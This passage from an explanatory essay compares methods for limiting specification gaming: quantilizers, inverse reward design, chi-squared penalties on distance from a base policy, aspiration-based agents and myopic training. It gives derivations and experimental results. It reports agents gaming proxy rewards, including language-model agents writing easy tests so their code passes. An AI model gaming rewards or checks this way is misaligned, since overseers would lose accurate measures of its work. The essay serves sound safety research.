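The bound assumes that harm is never negative. If harm means the discrepancy (the proxy score minus the true score), this assumption holds only if the proxy never underrates an action. Suppose it overrates half of the trusted actions by 1 point and underrates the other half by 1 point. The average discrepancy is zero, so the bound on harm would also be zero. But a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 may keep exactly the overrated half, which has an average discrepancy of 1.

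*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) extends the guarantee to proxies that underrate actions by at most *c*. If *k* is the average discrepancy under the trusted distribution, the quantilizer's average discrepancy is at most *k*/*q* + *c*(1 − *q*)/*q*. With *k* = 0.001 and *q* = 0.05, increasing *c* from 0 to 0.1 raises this bound from 0.02 to 1.92, so even slight underrating can make the guarantee useless. If the proxy can underrate or overrate an action by any amount, only imitation has a guarantee. *When to use quantilization* describes this as the realistic case for a fully general, autonomous task, because actions can have large and distant effects in either direction.

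Another problem is that a quantilizer can lose its bound on harm when it makes repeated choices. Suppose a task has ten steps, and at each step a person takes a high-scoring shortcut 5% of the time, independently of the other steps. Disaster follows only from taking all ten shortcuts, which the person does about once in ten trillion attempts. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.05 that chooses separately at each step takes every shortcut, so disaster is certain. Choosing once among complete policies would restore the bound, but SatisfIA, a research project on agents that don't maximize, points out that the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient algorithm for tasks with many steps. The algorithm represents the unknown harm as a penalty in the reward, so it would not cover a disaster that depends on a combination of steps.

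The designer also has to choose *q*. Suppose the proxy scores of the trusted actions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the proxy never underrates anything. The top fraction *q* has an average proxy score of 1 − *q*/2, so its average true score is at least 1 − *q*/2 − *k*/*q*. This guarantee is highest when *q* = √(2*k*). The best *q* is about 0.045 when *k* = 0.001, which guarantees an average true score of 0.955, and about 0.45 when *k* = 0.1, which guarantees only 0.55. The right *q* therefore depends on how much harm the trusted distribution already does. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open whether an agent could adjust its own threshold of this kind as it learns.

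Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of people playing. In one, a car had to climb out of a valley, and the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards, and the proxy rewarded leaning forwards. In the third, a pinball game, a player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, behaviour that Carey treated as undesirable.

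Agents trained to maximize the proxy gamed all three tasks, and the quantilizers got higher true scores. But the quantilizer did substantially better than plain imitation only in the hopping task with *q* = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two. Pinball was the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. The shortage of data may have contributed, since the top 1% of 380 pinball recordings is about four games. These results show that staying close to human play prevents gaming, but they are weak evidence that selecting the best of that play adds much.

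### Inverse reward design

A quantilizer takes the proxy as given and limits how hard the agent optimizes it. In inverse reward design, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the agent treat the written reward as evidence about the true one, but only for the situations the reward's designer had in mind.

In their model, a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass squares a robot crosses. Let *w* be the true weights and *w̃* the weights the designer wrote. Let φ̃ be the average feature counts when a robot follows the written reward in the training environment. The probability of each possible set of true weights is

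P(*w* | *w̃*) ∝ P(*w*) × exp(β *w*·φ̃) / *Z*(*w*).

P(*w*) is the prior, the probability of those weights before seeing the written reward. The constant β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. *Z*(*w*) is the sum of exp(β *w*·φ) over all the rewards she could have written, so the fraction compares her choice with the alternatives.

Suppose, for example, that she could have written only two rewards. One sends the robot along a path with no grass, and the other sends it along an equally long path with three grass squares. She wrote the first. If the true weight on grass is −1 and β = 1, the probability of this choice is 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 0.95. If the true weight is 0, the probability is 0.5. If the robot initially considered the two weights equally likely, it should now believe the weight is −1 with probability 0.95/(0.95 + 0.5), or about 66%.

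Now suppose there is also lava, which doesn't appear in training. Neither path crosses any lava, so the weight on lava is multiplied by zero everywhere in the formula and has no effect. The robot's belief about lava should therefore stay the same as its prior. The written reward gives lava a weight of zero, but the method does not treat this as evidence that lava is harmless.

This uncertainty doesn't make the robot cautious unless the planning method takes it into account. Suppose the prior gives lava a weight of 10, 0 or −10 with equal probability. The average is zero, so a robot that maximizes average reward would cross one lava square to save four steps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample possible weights and choose the route with the highest worst-case reward. If each step subtracts 1 point, the direct route of six steps scores −16 in the worst case and the detour of ten steps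 scores −10, so the robot takes the detour.

The researchers tested inverse reward design in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 5% lava. In the harder versions, the robot wasn't told the terrain of each square and instead received 50 numbers drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The researchers counted how often the robot entered lava. In the simple versions, robots that used inverse reward design reliably avoided it. In the harder versions, when the designer had fitted the reward to the raw numbers, they entered lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally. All methods did much worse when the reward came from a classifier that forced every square into a known category, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

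In another version, two sensors agreed during training, but one classed lava as grass and the other classed it as the target. A robot that follows the written reward may rely on the sensor that mistakes lava for the target. Under inverse reward design, the robot treats rewards based on either sensor as equally plausible, so it heads for a target that both recognize.

The drawback is that the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, even the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. The result also depends on what counts as a score of zero when comparing worst cases. In their preliminary tests, measuring scores relative to the feature counts seen in training worked best. They think this is because the test maps resembled the training maps.

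The main assumption is that the prior includes something close to the true reward. If the robot represented terrain only as colour values, probably no weighted sum of those values would match what the designer wants, so the method could not recover it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer further questions would be important. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a later version of the method, still needs a prior over true rewards and a practical way to update it. All of these experiments used environments small enough for a program to calculate the best route repeatedly, and the 2017 study had no human designers.

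### Staying close to a trusted policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan derive a version of the usual penalty on distance from a starting policy and give a guarantee for it. They call a reward function a reasonable proxy if it has a positive correlation *r* with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. A proxy can therefore qualify even if it is badly wrong in situations the base policy rarely reaches. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimized for the proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy, so a mediocre result doesn't count as hacking unless it is worse than the base policy's.

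The guarantee takes a few lines to derive. Rescale both rewards so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, and call them *G* (true) and *M* (proxy). Because their correlation is *r*, the proxy can be written as

*M* = *rG* + √(1 − *r*²) *E*,

where *E* also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with *G*. Averaging over the states and actions that a new policy visits and rearranging gives

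mean *G* = (mean *M* − √(1 − *r*²) × mean *E*)/*r*.

The new policy can raise the mean of *E* only by visiting different states and actions. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that mean is at most √χ². Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the sum of μ²/μ₀ over all states and actions, minus 1, where μ and μ₀ are the new and base policies' shares of visits. Therefore

mean *G* ≥ (mean *M* − √((1 − *r*²)χ²))/*r*.

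If the right side is positive, the new policy has a higher true reward than the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues train the policy to maximize the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is √(1 − *r*²) times the proxy's standard deviation.

For Gans's three outputs, *r* is about 0.88. A policy that always returns A has a χ² of about 1.04, and the formula guarantees a true score of at least 0.83. The actual score is 0.9. A policy that always returns C has a χ² of 49, and the formula guarantees only 0.37. The actual score is 0.4. The penalty is about 0.03 points for A and 0.24 for C, so A scores much higher on the combined objective, even though C has the higher proxy score.

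A penalty on actions can stay small even when those actions lead to very different results. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that usually gives slightly less insulin than the base policy takes almost the same action at each step, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on actions alone can almost never give a guarantee like theirs. The distinction between actions and their results matters for an agent that acts over many steps, but disappears for a chatbot that writes one response to one prompt.

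They tested the penalties on five tasks, three of them adapted from Pan and colleagues. In the glucose task they reversed Pan's objectives, so that health was the true reward and the cost of insulin dominated the proxy. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Tomato-watering grid |
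|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | Not run | 8.54 |

Every policy trained without a penalty scored far below the base policy. Among the policies trained on the proxy, the one with the χ² penalty scored best in each column, although a KL penalty on the states visited, which the table omits, did even better in the pandemic task, at −10.24. For the chatbot, the χ² penalty's advantage over the usual KL penalty was small compared with the variation between runs. The "true" reward in that task came from a larger reward model.

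Training on the true reward shows roughly how much improvement over the base policy was possible. The χ² penalty achieved about 84% of that improvement in the traffic task and 86% in the glucose task, but only 11% in the pandemic task. The results use whichever penalty strength gave the best true reward for each method, and a designer who cannot measure the true reward could not choose it that way. However, the χ² penalty on visits seemed to work over a wider range of strengths than penalties on actions.

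The training algorithm has to estimate χ² with a second network, so the guarantee holds for the trained policy only to the extent that the estimate is accurate. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition and also takes the correlation under a reference policy as given.

### Agents with a target to meet

For the reasons Heitzig gives, SatisfIA replaces the instruction to maximize with an aspiration, which is a target value or range for the expected total of some measure. For example, an agent told to buy three apples has no reason to buy a fourth.

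In the simplest version, the agent has a model of its environment and aims for an exact expected total. It proceeds as follows:

1. For each state and action, it calculates the lowest and highest expected totals still possible.
2. It picks one action that can bring the expected total to the target or just below, and another that can bring it to the target or just above.
3. It chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the expected total equal the target.
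4. After seeing the result, it moves the target to the same relative position in the new state's range, and repeats.

In SatisfIA's example, an agent can walk to a market, take public transport that arrives in time with probability 2/3, or stay at home. At the market it can buy three apples or six. Suppose the target is an expected total of three. With public transport, the expected total can range from two to four, and three is the midpoint. If the agent arrives in time, the range becomes three to six, so the target moves to the new midpoint, 4.5, and the agent buys three or six apples with equal probability. The expected total is 2/3 × 4.5 = 3, which matches the original target, but the agent comes home with zero, three or six apples, each with probability 1/3. Walking and buying three apples would give exactly three every time.

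Both plans satisfy the guarantee because it covers only the average. SatisfIA gives a more alarming example, in which an agent asked to restore the pre-industrial climate meets its temperature target by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The algorithm's intermediate actions are meant to avoid such extremes, and the designer can add criteria, such as low variance, for choosing among the many policies that meet the target.

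*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several measures at once. For example, a shopper could ask for ten pieces of fruit, any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The paper proves that the expected totals fall within the target set if some policy can achieve this, the agent's model of the environment is correct, and the environment has finitely many states and never returns to an earlier one. It also suggests safety criteria, such as preferring actions that leave the agent less able to make the environment unpredictable. Because these criteria could be flawed too, it recommends combining them into a score that makes safer actions more likely without always choosing the safest.

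The tests so far concern whether the algorithm is practical. In random tree-shaped environments with two actions per step, the number of policies the algorithm had to calculate beforehand seemed to grow only in proportion to the number of measures. Preliminary experiments with a single measure suggest that an agent could learn the necessary quantities by reinforcement learning. Neither set of tests examined whether these agents avoid gaming a flawed measure, or how much performance they give up. SatisfIA also requires a hand-written decision algorithm, which rules out a single large network that learns how to decide, such as a language model used as an agent.

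Two ways of meeting the same proxy target can also have different true scores. Suppose the target for Gans's outputs is a mean proxy score of 0.60. Returning A 86% of the time and B otherwise meets the target, with a mean true score of about 0.86. So does returning C 75% of the time and B otherwise, but the mean true score is then 0.45. The target removes the pressure towards C but still allows it, so the result depends on the other criteria used to choose outputs.

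### Training without distant rewards

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, expects agents that optimize less strongly in general to lose too much performance for the method to be worthwhile. It describes limiting the planning horizon as a way to restrict optimization over long periods without reducing performance over short ones. In this approach, called myopic training, outcomes beyond a fixed horizon do not affect how the algorithm updates the agent.

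Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. If passing the tests earns reward for both steps, training can make easy tests more common. Under myopic training, the reward for the tests depends only on whether an overseer approves of them, so later results don't encourage easy tests. The Google DeepMind report cites 2025 experiments by Farquhar and colleagues in which this combination of short horizons and approval avoided multi-step reward hacking in language-model agents, including on a programming task of this kind.

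The method can't prevent gaming within a single step, such as writing tests that merely look thorough. It also shifts the work of looking ahead onto the overseer, who has to recognize which early steps will prove useful. Wang and colleagues' audits similarly rely on a trusted score.

### What the designer has to trust instead

| Method | What must be right | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
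| Quantilizer | The trusted distribution's average harm, and a limit on how far the proxy underrates | Expected harm at most 1/*q* times that of the distribution | Little gain when good actions are rare |
| Inverse reward design | The prior, and the model of how designers choose rewards | Correct probabilities for the possible true rewards | Avoids unfamiliar benefits |
| χ² penalty on visits | The correlation under the base policy | A lower bound on the change in true reward | From small to most of the possible gain |
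| Aspiration-based agent | The range, the measures and the model of the environment | Expected totals within the range | Not yet measured |
| Myopic training with approval | The overseer's foresight | No reward for gaming that pays off only beyond the horizon | Long plans depend on the overseer |

People can get each of these things wrong, just as they can an objective, but some are easier to check. A designer can sample from a trusted distribution now, whereas she can't yet observe how a policy will behave after future optimization. If 3,000 independent samples contain no disaster, she can be about 95% confident that the disaster rate is below 0.001, and a quantilizer with *q* = 0.05 then has a disaster rate below 0.02. If the true rate is twice as high, the bound doubles. A small mistake about the distribution therefore has a limited effect, whereas a small flaw in an objective can change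 which option scores highest. The designer still has to recognize a disaster in the samples, which is hard if the harm appears only months later.

The trusted behaviour can also change once people know how it will be used. A discussion of *When to use quantilization* considers a school that picks randomly among teachers whose students' test scores exceed a threshold. This works if the average amount of score inflation is fixed, but if all the teachers start teaching to the test as much as they can, the average the school measured beforehand no longer applies.

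The correlation in Laidlaw and colleagues' method is harder to check, because the cases that lower it may be rare. A designer who samples twenty of Gans's outputs will probably not see C. If she sees both A and B and nothing else, the correlation in her sample is 1. The formula then sets the penalty to zero, and further optimization leads to C. She could use a deliberately low estimate, but she couldn't determine from the data how low it should be.

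Sampling is even less helpful for a prior over true rewards. Inverse reward design handles lava well because the prior can assign weights to lava's features. If no feature represents something that matters, neither the written reward nor more samples of familiar situations will reveal it. Aspiration-based agents have the same problem because their measures can also omit something that matters. They also need a correct model of the environment, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that world models can fail badly over long horizons.

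The methods that stay close to familiar behaviour become less useful when that behaviour isn't good enough. If only one in a million outputs of the trusted distribution solves a hard problem, a quantilizer needs a *q* of about one in a million to return a solution reliably. Its expected harm could then be up to a million times that of the trusted distribution. To keep the chance of disaster below 2%, the designer would have to know that the trusted distribution causes disaster in fewer than one in 50 million outputs, and confirming that by sampling would take about 150 million harmless examples.
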